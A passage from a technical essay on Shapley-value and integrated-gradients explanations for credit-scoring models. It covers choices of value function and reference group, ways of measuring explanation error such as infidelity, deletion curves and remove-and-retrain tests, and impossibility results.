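Two inputs that have the same effect in a model can also get different amounts of credit. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is 1 or 2, and take the case (2, 2). If 90 percent of the reference group have a 2 on the first input and only 10 percent have a 2 on the second, the contributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Some researchers see this as a breach of the Shapley value's symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. If an applicant is refused, a fault shared by nearly everyone in the reference group therefore gets very little of the blame.

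### Credit for an input that the model never uses

The interventional and conditional rules can give different results even for a very simple model. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so that the second input has no effect on the output. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is (1, 1).

The only hard step is the conditional average when the second input alone is known. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the standard formula for normal variables, which for two inputs becomes

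$$E[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = \mu_1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_2)}\,(x_2-\mu_2) = 0 + 0.8 \times (1-0) = 0.8$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means. The value functions are then:

| Known inputs | Interventional v | Conditional v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders of joining. Under the interventional rule, the first input adds 1 in both of them, and the second input adds nothing:

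$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

Under the conditional rule, the second input adds 0.8 when it joins first:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4$$

An input that the model ignores gets 40 percent of the credit. If the correlation between the two inputs is ρ, the ignored input's share is ρ/2, so two almost identical inputs split the credit almost evenly. Janzing and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal, and the ignored input gets exactly half.

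This is consistent with the Shapley value's guarantee that a player who never changes the total gets nothing. The total here is v, and under the conditional rule the second input changes v from 0 to 0.8. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the input changes f.

In credit, the first input could be card utilisation and the second the total card balance, which the model receives but gives no weight. A lender that relied on conditional values might then list "high card balances" as a reason, and the applicant could pay off a balance without changing the score. Such a notice would also be hard to reconcile with the commentary's rule about scored factors.

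### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional rule is simply the wrong one. They separate a person's real features from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. In life, balances and utilisation move together. But an analyst can type in a new utilisation figure and leave the balance alone, and the output will respond only to what the analyst typed. To describe this they borrow the notation do(…), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for setting a variable by hand rather than observing it. If Y is the model's output, then

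$$E[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function, which gets its name from this equation. The equation holds however the features affect one another in the world, because it relies only on the fact that a program's inputs cause its output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but found it hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which amounts to using the interventional rule. Janzing and colleagues think that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional rule, and that approximating the conditional rule more closely therefore makes the explanations worse.

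Aas and colleagues warn that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", because real features rarely are. They want v(S) to be as close as possible to the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who learns only that the second input is 1 should expect an output of 0.8, but the interventional figure, which doesn't use that information, is 0.

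Another objection to the interventional rule is that it can create people who could not exist, because it combines one person's values with another's. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. A credit model might have to score someone with no cards and 85 percent card utilisation. Nair and colleagues note that a fitted model is unreliable outside the range of its data, and suggest treating strongly correlated predictors as a single one. The objection about impossible profiles is probably the more serious one for lenders, because an attribution could depend on how the model treats profiles that nobody trained or tested it on.

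Supporters of conditional and interventional Shapley values have each run experiments that favored their own definition. Aas and colleagues simulated three features with correlations from 0 to 0.98 and a linear model that adds them up, and measured error against the conditional Shapley value. The version of SHAP that assumes independence did well when the features were independent, but all their alternatives were more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, on simulated data and on motion data from smartphones, and found that the interventional values had smaller errors. They measured error against the feature's weight times its difference from its average, which is the interventional value for a linear model. These experiments can show how well software computes a given definition, but not which definition to use.

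In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the application. Interventional values are true to the model because only inputs the model uses can get credit. Conditional values spread credit over all inputs that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data. The researchers tried both in two settings.

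The first test used a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. It ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking was interventional. This was close to inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is exactly how far the log-odds move when that feature is set to its average. Still, the test shows what an applicant loses under the other rule, which ranks some features near the top even though they have little or no effect on the prediction.

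The second setting was cancer research, where the aim is to learn about the biology rather than the model. The researchers took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Then they fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The lasso may drop a gene that matters in favour of a correlated one, and the conditional rule gives the dropped gene some credit. When the researchers instead used an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, the interventional values spread the credit too. Some apparent faults in an explanation can therefore come from the model and be fixed by changing it.

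Credit for unused inputs can also help show whether other features are standing in for them. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Their model did not use body mass index, but the conditional rule gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use. A lender that had removed a protected characteristic from its model could use the same method to look for signs that other features were standing in for it, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations can also find such features.

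Watson also holds that no rule is better in general, and considers another that fills in the missing features with the values they would take if someone actually changed the known ones in the world. Watson calls this rule interventional too, so "causal" is a less confusing name. In the two-input example, its answer depends on which input affects the other. If the second affects the first, raising the second to 1 would raise the first to 0.8 on average, and the first input gets 0.6 and the second 0.4. If the first affects the second, or something else affects both, raising the second would not change the first, and the first input gets 1 and the second 0. The correlation is 0.8 in every case, so data on these two inputs could not show which split is right.

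| Value function | Question it suits | Credit in the two-input example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single baseline | Why does the output differ from the output for this one profile? | 1 and 0, against (0, 0) |
| Interventional | Which inputs does the model use to tell this case from the group? | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | Which facts about the case would lead someone to expect this output? | 0.6 and 0.4 |
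| Causal | Which real changes would move the output, including through other features? | Depends on what causes what |

The interventional or single-baseline rule is better for a refusal notice, because the notice has to describe what the lender's system scored. Someone planning what to change in their life needs the causal rule, but lenders seldom know enough about causes to apply it.

Interventional values are also easier to compute for some models. Marzouk and colleagues prove that for decision trees, linear regressions and sets of trees that predict a number, the time needed to compute them grows manageably with the size of the problem. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard when the reference group is an ordinary data set, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. For neural networks, even single-baseline values are hard to compute. To compute conditional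 values, Aas and colleagues first had to estimate how the features depend on each other, and their method of weighting similar people in the data worked well only when few features were known. Popular SHAP programs typically compute interventional values, but you can't tell from the name alone which kind a program uses.

### Baselines in integrated gradients

Neural networks often get a different treatment. Integrated gradients, a method that FinRegLab says lenders tend to use for such models, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way:

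$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and the fraction is the slope of the output with respect to input i. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The formula includes a baseline, which the user has to supply. Sarpong and Commey list common choices: all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data or, for an image, a blurred copy. Because the first factor is xᵢ − xᵢ′, an input equal to its baseline always gets zero credit. If the baseline for an image is solid black, black pixels can never get credit, even when the model's task is to detect a black object.

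The earlier product f = x₁x₂ shows how the baseline changes the result. For the case (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the slope for each input is α, which integrates to one half, so each input gets 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. An all-zero baseline is convenient for software, but in a credit model it would mean comparing a refused applicant with a person who has no income, no accounts and no history, which is a strange comparison.

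### When the reference reverses the conclusion

The same thing happens with real data as in the scorecard example. Woźnica and colleagues trained a model on a public credit data set with ten variables and explained its prediction for one customer who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important variable when this customer was compared with all customers, or only with those who had repaid, who made up most of the data. When the customer was compared with other defaulters, income mattered less than the number of payments more than 90 days late and the utilisation of credit lines. Whether utilisation counted for or against the customer also depended on the comparison group. It pushed the prediction below the average for defaulters but above the average for each of the other two groups.

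The choice of reference group can also affect an investigation into discrimination. Watson studied COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its code is secret, so Watson trained a model to imitate its scores for violent risk, using data on about 12,000 people arrested in Florida. He then explained the scores of the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, using two reference groups. The first, the default, was everyone in the data. The second was 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one earlier offence but were in the lower half for predicted risk. Under the interventional rule, the gap between Black and white defendants in how much race added to the score was significantly larger with the second group, so an auditor who kept the default would have seen weaker evidence of bias.

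Watson concludes that the reference should depend on who is asking and what they are deciding. In one example, two imaginary patients with identical medical data want to lower their risk of diabetes getting worse, but one refuses to give up carbohydrates and the other refuses to give up fat. When each patient is compared with a suitable reference group, the first patient's explanation gives 95 units to body mass index and 29 to blood pressure, while the second's gives 43 and 67. Choosing the reference this way is reasonable when the patient and doctor want the same thing, but it is more of a concern in lending, where the party that chooses the reference has its own interests. A lender that preferred to cite length of history, which applicants can rarely dispute or change, could do so in the scorecard by comparing everyone with the maximum.

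Deliberate choices of this kind may be hard to spot. Woźnica and colleagues trained a model to detect heart disease and drew its partial dependence plot for one variable. Such a plot shows the average prediction when everyone is given the same value of that variable and keeps their own values of the others, for each possible value in turn. Its height at the patient's own value is the interventional v(S) when S contains only that variable. On the original data, the plot showed a clear and steady relationship. The researchers then used an algorithm to alter the data slightly in order to change the plot. The distribution of each variable stayed very similar, and the model's predictions moved by only 0.07 on average, but the relationship disappeared from the plot. It also disappeared from a second kind of plot, which uses conditional averages, so switching from the interventional rule to the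 conditional one would not have recovered it.

The algorithm was searching for misleading data, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. Because this is possible, an auditor who accepts both the model and the reference data from the same company has not really checked the explanation. The researchers advise drawing these plots on several data sets, such as the training and test data.

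## How explanation error is defined and measured

Explanation error is the distance between an explanation and the correct answer to a stated question about a stated target. The question has to be stated because an explanation can be wrong only as an answer to a particular question. For the applicant with 110 points, payment history is the correct top reason if the comparison is with all applicants, but not if it is with people who barely passed.

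For an attribution, the question has to specify the output, the reference and the value function. Together these determine one correct list of contributions, φ*. A simple way to measure the error of another list, φ̂, is the average absolute difference over the d features:

$$\text{error}(\hat\phi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i^*\bigr|$$

A lender that prints only four reasons may care more about top-k agreement, the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common. An explanation with small numerical errors can still score badly on this measure, because those errors can change which of two nearly equal inputs makes the top k.

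### Where the error comes from

Suppose the right comparison for the applicant is with people who were barely approved, but the lender's software uses all applicants as its default reference. It also explains a surrogate instead of the scorecard, and estimates the surrogate's Shapley values from a sample. Nobody would need a surrogate or a sample for a scorecard, but the example makes it possible to see each error separately. The shortfalls might be:

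| Stage | Payment history | Utilisation | Length of history | Average change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 5 | 35 | 2 | |
| Exact answer with the wrong reference | 30 | 20 | 15 | 17.7 |
| Exact answer for the surrogate | 27 | 22 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Sampled estimate | 28 | 21 | 16 | 0.7 |

The total error is the sum of the three steps:

$$\hat\phi - \phi^* = \underbrace{(\phi^{\text{ref}} - \phi^*)}_{\text{wrong question}} + \underbrace{(\phi^{\text{sur}} - \phi^{\text{ref}})}_{\text{poor surrogate}} + \underbrace{(\hat\phi - \phi^{\text{sur}})}_{\text{approximation}}$$

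The final list is off by 17 points per feature on average, a little less than the errors from the three steps combined, because some of them cancel. A larger sample would reduce only the last 0.7. Computing Shapley values more precisely, which a software vendor may advertise, would not reduce the 17.7.

Approximation can add a large error. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict Shapley values in a single step, which is fast enough for live fraud checks, and compared them with a slow, careful calculation. The two methods agreed on the top feature 90 percent of the time when the value function set missing features to zero, 63 percent when it used conditional values, and 53 percent when it filled in missing features from counterfactual cases. Sampling software also adds noise because its results vary between runs.

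The lender then loses more information by turning the numbers into phrases. Shortfalls of 28, 21 and 16 would produce the same three reasons in the same order as shortfalls of 60, 3 and 2. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, asks how much is lost when a lender compresses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 features into four reason codes. The researchers could not measure this because the credit bureau that supplied their data required them to hide some feature names. The tests described below also stop before this step, so a lender could pass all of them and still send a misleading letter.

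### Comparison with a known answer

The most direct test runs the explanation software on a model whose correct attribution the tester already knows. The error is the difference between the software's attribution and the correct one. The model can be a scorecard, since subtraction gives its exact contributions, or a formula that the tester made up.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 imaginary credit scores from a formula:

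$$\text{Score} = 850 + 2.5\,\text{History} - 15\,\text{Inquiries} - 4\,\text{Delinquencies} - 100\,\text{Utilisation}$$

Each feature was equally likely to take any value in its range, and the features were independent. History ran from 0 to 50, so it was 12.5 away from its mean on average, and its average contribution, ignoring the sign, was 2.5 × 12.5 = 31.25 points. The same calculation gives 37.5 for inquiries, 24 for delinquencies and 25 for utilisation. Li then trained several kinds of model on the scores, all with low error, and explained them with SHAP. For a random forest, the four values, in the same order, were 29.6, 35.8, 22.4 and 24. For one neural network they were 35.4, 37.8, 25.4 and 22.6, which reverses the order of delinquencies and utilisation.

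The gap between SHAP's values and the known values might not be an explanation error. The known values belong to the formula, but SHAP was explaining the neural network, which may have learned slightly different weights. Faithfulness here means agreement between an explanation and the behaviour of the model it describes, so a gap caused by the network's weights would not count against SHAP. Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data, and under that definition the gap counts against the explanation whatever its cause. A tester could check the cause by running SHAP on the formula itself, where any remaining gap would have to come from SHAP.

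Models whose correct explanations are known also tend to be easy to explain. On an additive model, a program that tried only one order of adding the features, instead of thousands, would still get a perfect result. Software that passes a test on an additive model such as a scorecard could therefore fail on a model with many interactions.

### Infidelity

For most deployed models, nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this a paradox, since judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of the model's behavior, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. The problem is less severe than it sounds, because a tester can usually run the model on any input, and can therefore change an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

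Infidelity is the most literal version of this idea. Shanklin and colleagues give the definition, which comes from work by Yeh and others in 2019:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here s is the model's score, x is the case, and I is a random change to the input. The term φᵀI is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the actual change. The test takes a model, an attribution and a rule for choosing the changes, and returns an average squared error, where zero is best.

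Infidelity can be calculated for the scorecard by coding each feature as 1 when it has the applicant's value and 0 when it has the value for barely approved applicants, then switching one feature at a time. The correct attribution, −5, −35 and −2, predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. An attribution of −15, −20 and −7 also adds up to −42, but its errors are 10, 15 and 5 points, so its infidelity is (100 + 225 + 25)/3, or about 117.

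Which explanation has the lowest infidelity can depend on the rule for choosing the changes. In the earlier example of two factors that add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, the Shapley values are 2 and 2, with 3 and 2.5 for the two independent factors. If the tester corrects one factor at a time, the log-odds fall by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the exact Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. A list of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 has an infidelity of zero, even though it adds up to 13.5 and the model's output rose by only 9.5.

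Shanklin and colleagues mention the reverse case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so an explanation that assigns no credit to either factor scores best on a test that corrects one factor at a time.

Testers can catch such effects by changing several features at once, but then they have to decide how much weight to give each combination. KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating Shapley values, minimises a squared error of this kind with one particular set of weights. A tester who used those weights would find, by construction, that Shapley values had the lowest error of any attributions that add up to the right total.

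Simpler checks don't require exact numbers. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount in models of Californian house prices and wine quality. On the housing data, the feature that SHAP or LIME ranked top moved the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one in 94 percent of cases. On the wine data, which has eleven correlated chemical measurements, this held in 74 percent of cases for SHAP and 80 percent for LIME. The sizes of the attributions were much less reliable than their ranking. The ratio between the effects of the top two features failed to match the ratio of their attributions, within a set tolerance, in 33 to 70 percent of cases. Spieker and colleagues warn that a failed check doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is at fault. SHAP compares a case with a reference that may be far from it, so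 its attributions need not predict the effect of a small shift.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test uses only the order of the features. The tester removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and so on, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly. Shanklin and colleagues give the formula for one common summary, the area over the perturbation curve:

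$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

S_k is the set of the k top-ranked features, x with S_k removed is the case without those features, and L is the number of steps. In practice, removing a feature means replacing its value with an average, a zero or a random value. An insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the top features first, so the score should rise quickly.

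For the refused applicant, s should measure support for the refusal, so each bracket is the number of points gained. Moving utilisation to the reference first, then payment history, then length of history gives cumulative gains of 0, 35, 40 and 42, averaging 29.25. The reverse order gives 0, 2, 7 and 42, averaging 12.75, so the first ranking correctly scores higher. However, an attribution of 15 to utilisation, 14 to payment history and 13 to length of history would also score 29.25, even though it badly understates how much utilisation mattered.

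The more serious problem is that removing features can produce an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike any in the training data. Examples are a photograph with a third of its pixels replaced by grey and a credit file with no accounts and three late payments. If the score drops sharply on such an input, the removed features may have mattered, or the model may just be responding erratically because the input is off-distribution. The interventional value function has the same problem with impossible profiles, but here the problem affects the test as well as the explanation.

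It also lets people game the test. Cai and colleagues describe work by Wang and Wang, who optimized the deletion score directly by searching for the removal order that changed the prediction most. An order found this way scores very well because it exploits the removal procedure, and it does not necessarily describe how the model handled the original case.

Some researchers have used generative models to replace removed features with more realistic values. Cai and colleagues object that this makes it harder to know what the test has changed. They also note that most attribution methods depend on a baseline, so a test that removes features differently from an explanation can be biased against that explanation.

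### Remove and retrain

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy: let a model get used to the altered inputs before judging the explanation. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Explain the model's output for every case in the training and test data.
2. Remove the top-ranked features from each case, for instance the top half.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
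4. Measure the new model's accuracy. The further it has fallen, the better the explanation was supposed to be.

Because the new model is trained only on altered cases, such cases now resemble its training data, and a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed features carried information. On this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing features at random.

Cai and colleagues argue that much of this apparent failure comes from the test. ROAR is based on the assumption that removing the important features leaves the data nearly useless, but an explanation shows only what the model used, which may be just part of the useful information in the data. If utilisation and total card balance carry almost the same information and the model uses only utilisation, a perfect explanation will rank the balance last. A model retrained without utilisation will then use the balance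 instead and lose little accuracy, so ROAR will give the explanation a poor score even though it is correct.

Cai and colleagues' main finding concerns features with negative attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores, so it keeps those with large negative scores, which counted against the predicted class and can be very informative. Suppose every credit file holds one favourable item and one unfavourable item, and the model predicts every outcome correctly. For people who defaulted, the explanation ranks the unfavourable item first, so ROAR removes it and leaves only the favourable one. For people who repaid, ROAR removes the favourable item and leaves only the unfavourable one. A new model can then predict perfectly by learning this reversed pattern, so flawless explanations would get the worst possible score. Cai and colleagues prove a general version for problems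 with many classes, in which the removal makes evidence that mainly supports another class more useful for predicting the original one.

Parts of an object that the model recognised can also get negative scores. If a patch of fur raises an image model's raw score for "cat" by 1 and its raw score for "lynx" by 2, the probability of "cat" may go down. If it does, an explanation of that probability will give the patch a negative score, even though the patch looks like a cat.

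The simplest fix is to remove features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. In one of the paper's image examples, with 90 percent of the features removed this way, the retrained model's accuracy was 6 percent lower than after random removal. Standard ROAR left enough of the object for the model to do better. This fix does not solve the problem of duplicate features.

Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the procedure by keeping the top-ranked features, removing the rest, and measuring the remaining accuracy. In the same example, accuracy was more than 20 percent higher with the top tenth of features than with the tenth that ROAR left. Duplicates are less of a problem here because an explanation needs to capture only enough of the useful information, not all of it.

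Any test that trains a new model is open to the objection that the new model didn't make the decision. A loan applicant wants to know what the lender's model did with their file, and a second model can show only what could be learned from the data. Cai and colleagues partly address this by proposing to retrain only the last layer of the original network and freeze the rest. They report that this is also about 100 times faster when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. This seems closer to testing what the original model did, but the frozen layers still process inputs they were not trained on.

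### Commercial tools on credit models

Most of these tests were developed for images. Blattner and colleagues designed their own for credit and used them on tools that companies sell to lenders. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build models that predict whether a credit card applicant would default within two years of opening the card. The two complex models, a neural network and an XGBoost model, each used 652 features. The simpler ones included a logistic regression with far fewer features.

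The researchers picked 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10 percent chance of default, and treated them as refused. They asked five companies to name four features that drove each refusal, and ran four open-source tools to do the same. Six of the nine used SHAP and three used LIME.

The study had no correct answers to compare explanations against, so it used two tests of faithfulness, which it calls fidelity. The nearest-neighbour test finds another real applicant with almost the same values on the four named features and checks whether the model would refuse that person too. If the model would approve them, something other than the four features must have mattered. The perturbation test changes the four features in the applicant's favour and records how far the predicted risk falls and whether it falls below the 10 percent limit. The study compared both results with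 those for four random features.

| Tool | Neighbours approved, complex models (lower is better) | Refusals overturned, complex models (higher is better) | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Refusals overturned, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, ranked by adverse contribution | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

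On the complex models, the four SHAP tools in the first row were clearly better than chance. LIME was barely better than chance, and in the perturbation test the LIME tools beat random features only 56 percent of the time. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, probably because it fits a straight line and a logistic regression is a straight line on the log-odds scale.

The other two SHAP tools ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. On the complex models, between 15 and 24 percent of their neighbours were approved, compared with at most 6 percent for the SHAP tools that ranked features by adverse contribution. The study found that small implementation choices mattered less than the type of tool, but the choice of ranking apparently had a large effect.

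Even the best tool overturned only 15 percent of refusals on the complex models. This is weak evidence against the explanations. Some applicants were far above the limit, and there may be no four features among the 652 that could bring them below it. The study also changed the four features without changing anything correlated with them, which rarely happens in practice.

The two tests also treat correlated features differently. A neighbour who matches the applicant on utilisation will usually have a similar card balance. A tool could therefore do well on the nearest-neighbour test by naming a correlated feature that the model ignores, but the perturbation test would catch this error. Conditional and interventional Shapley values differ in a similar way.

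Blattner and colleagues caution that such results can be used to rank the tools against each other and against chance, but not to confirm that the features a tool named were the most important.

### Why two tests can reverse a ranking

A lender using the table to choose a tool for a logistic regression model would pick a different one depending on the test. SHAP does better on the nearest-neighbour test, with 9 percent of neighbours approved against LIME's 18 percent, but LIME does better on the perturbation test, with 16 percent of refusals overturned against SHAP's 9 percent.

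Shanklin and colleagues prove that this can happen even with no noise and no approximation. They call two tests rank-non-equivalent if some pair of explanations of the same output exists that the tests put in opposite orders. Their example uses infidelity and two tests that take in a set of selected features, here the top two. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when the model keeps only those two, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the model loses those two, so a large fall is good:

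$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

R is the selected set. The model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The three explanations to be judged are:

| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
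| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test, and any two of the tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Explanation A exactly matches the drop in score from removing each of the four features alone, so its infidelity is zero. But feature 1 contributes little without the others, and the model scores only 1 with just features 1 and 2. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when removed one at a time because each can substitute for the other. Removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1, which is why C does best on comprehensiveness. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

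Shanklin and colleagues cite researchers who drew pessimistic conclusions from disagreements like this. One group judged some faithfulness measures too unreliable for real use, and another doubted whether faithfulness was a sensible goal for a certain class of networks. Shanklin and colleagues themselves consider "faithful" an incomplete requirement. A list of features could mean that the model needed them, that they were enough by themselves, or that each had an effect of a certain size. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

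This seems right for the example, where every number is exact and no better measurement could remove the conflict, but it is less clear for real tests. The LIME and SHAP results might conflict because the two tests examine different claims, or because changing four features on their own produces unusual credit files. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could be part of the question in one setting and a source of measurement error in another.

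### Test scores and usefulness to people

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tried to find out which way of scoring explanations predicts whether they help anyone. They tested eight versions of the Shapley value that differed in how they filled in missing features, using five data sets, including one of real financial transactions. Thirty-seven people, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with a model's score and one of the eight explanations, or with no explanation. The study collected 3,735 reviews.

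The scores included a deletion test based on the model's uncertainty, H:

$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)}) - H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)}) - H(x^{(0)})}$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the case with its top k features removed. If the explanation is good, removing those features quickly makes the model uncertain, so lower values are better. The version that set missing features to zero had the best value, 0.11, but the reviewers found it the most confusing, and their odds of calling it clear were 0.57 times the average. For the version with the best insertion score, 0.95, those odds were 0.68 times the average. Across individual cases, none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

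No version reliably improved the accuracy of people's decisions. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But three versions raised people's confidence, multiplying the odds of a more confident answer by about 1.5. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

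The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. The finding on clarity is firmer, but it doesn't show that deletion tests fail at what they are meant to measure, which is agreement with the model. A faithful explanation can be confusing, or can describe a model that is wrong about the case. People were much less likely to decide correctly when the model's score was far off. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping deletion-test scores for debugging, and testing usefulness separately with the people who will use the explanations.

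### What attributions cannot guarantee

Even an attribution with no error at all can be useless for some purposes. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They consider someone who sees an attribution and has to infer how the model behaves near the case, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem has three main assumptions:

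- The method is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its reference value.
- The method is linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that can bend freely near the case, as neural networks can.

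Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case over the possible models, the probability of answering "raise" when that is true plus the probability of answering "lower" when that is true is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

Two scoring rules for card utilisation show why:

| Utilisation | Points under rule A | Points under rule B |
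| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% (the applicant) | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 24 | 16 |
| 30% (the reference) | 55 | 55 |

The attribution of −35 for utilisation is exactly right under both rules. Yet paying off a little of the balance gains 4 points under rule A and loses 4 under rule B, and nobody could tell from the −35 which would happen. If the reference is a group rather than one profile, a flexible model can offset a change in its scores with an opposite change elsewhere, which keeps the group's average the same.

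The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee, so it doesn't imply that attributions mislead people half the time in practice. Rule B is strange, and a lender could exclude it by requiring that lower utilisation never reduces the points awarded. Some lenders impose constraints of this kind. The theorem also doesn't address the question attributions were built to answer, which is how to divide the difference from the reference. Nor does it cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as the plain slope of the output at the case, although a slope can mislead about larger changes.

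Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, for a concrete task, running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method. For example, someone who wants to know what the model predicts at 80 percent utilisation can enter that value and check the output.

Shanklin and colleagues hold that a test can give a definite result once the claim and the comparison are settled, so conflicting tests do not make explanation error unmeasurable. Settling them may be hard, as with credit factors that act together, but many disputes are narrower. If a lender cites total card balance and someone suspects that the model ignores it, they can change only the balance, and a single change in the score proves that the model uses it. If the applicant with 110 points finds that the bureau recorded 85 percent utilisation when the true figure was 30 percent, the lender can rerun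 the scorecard with the correction. The new score is 145, which is still a refusal, and no other faithfulness test could change that result.

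## Repeated runs and rival methods on one model

Comparing the applicant with barely approved people in the scorecard gives shortfalls of 5, 35 and 2 every time. A lender with a more complex model usually uses software that samples, so a second run on the same applicant can give different reasons even though the model and the score have not changed. Another explanation method may give different reasons again. More computing power can remove the variation between runs, but it often does not reduce the disagreement between methods.

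### Where the randomness comes from

Software that estimates Shapley values may evaluate only a random selection of the groups of features, and it may fill in the missing features from a random sample of the reference group instead of everyone in it. LIME alters copies of the case at random. All these random choices depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator.

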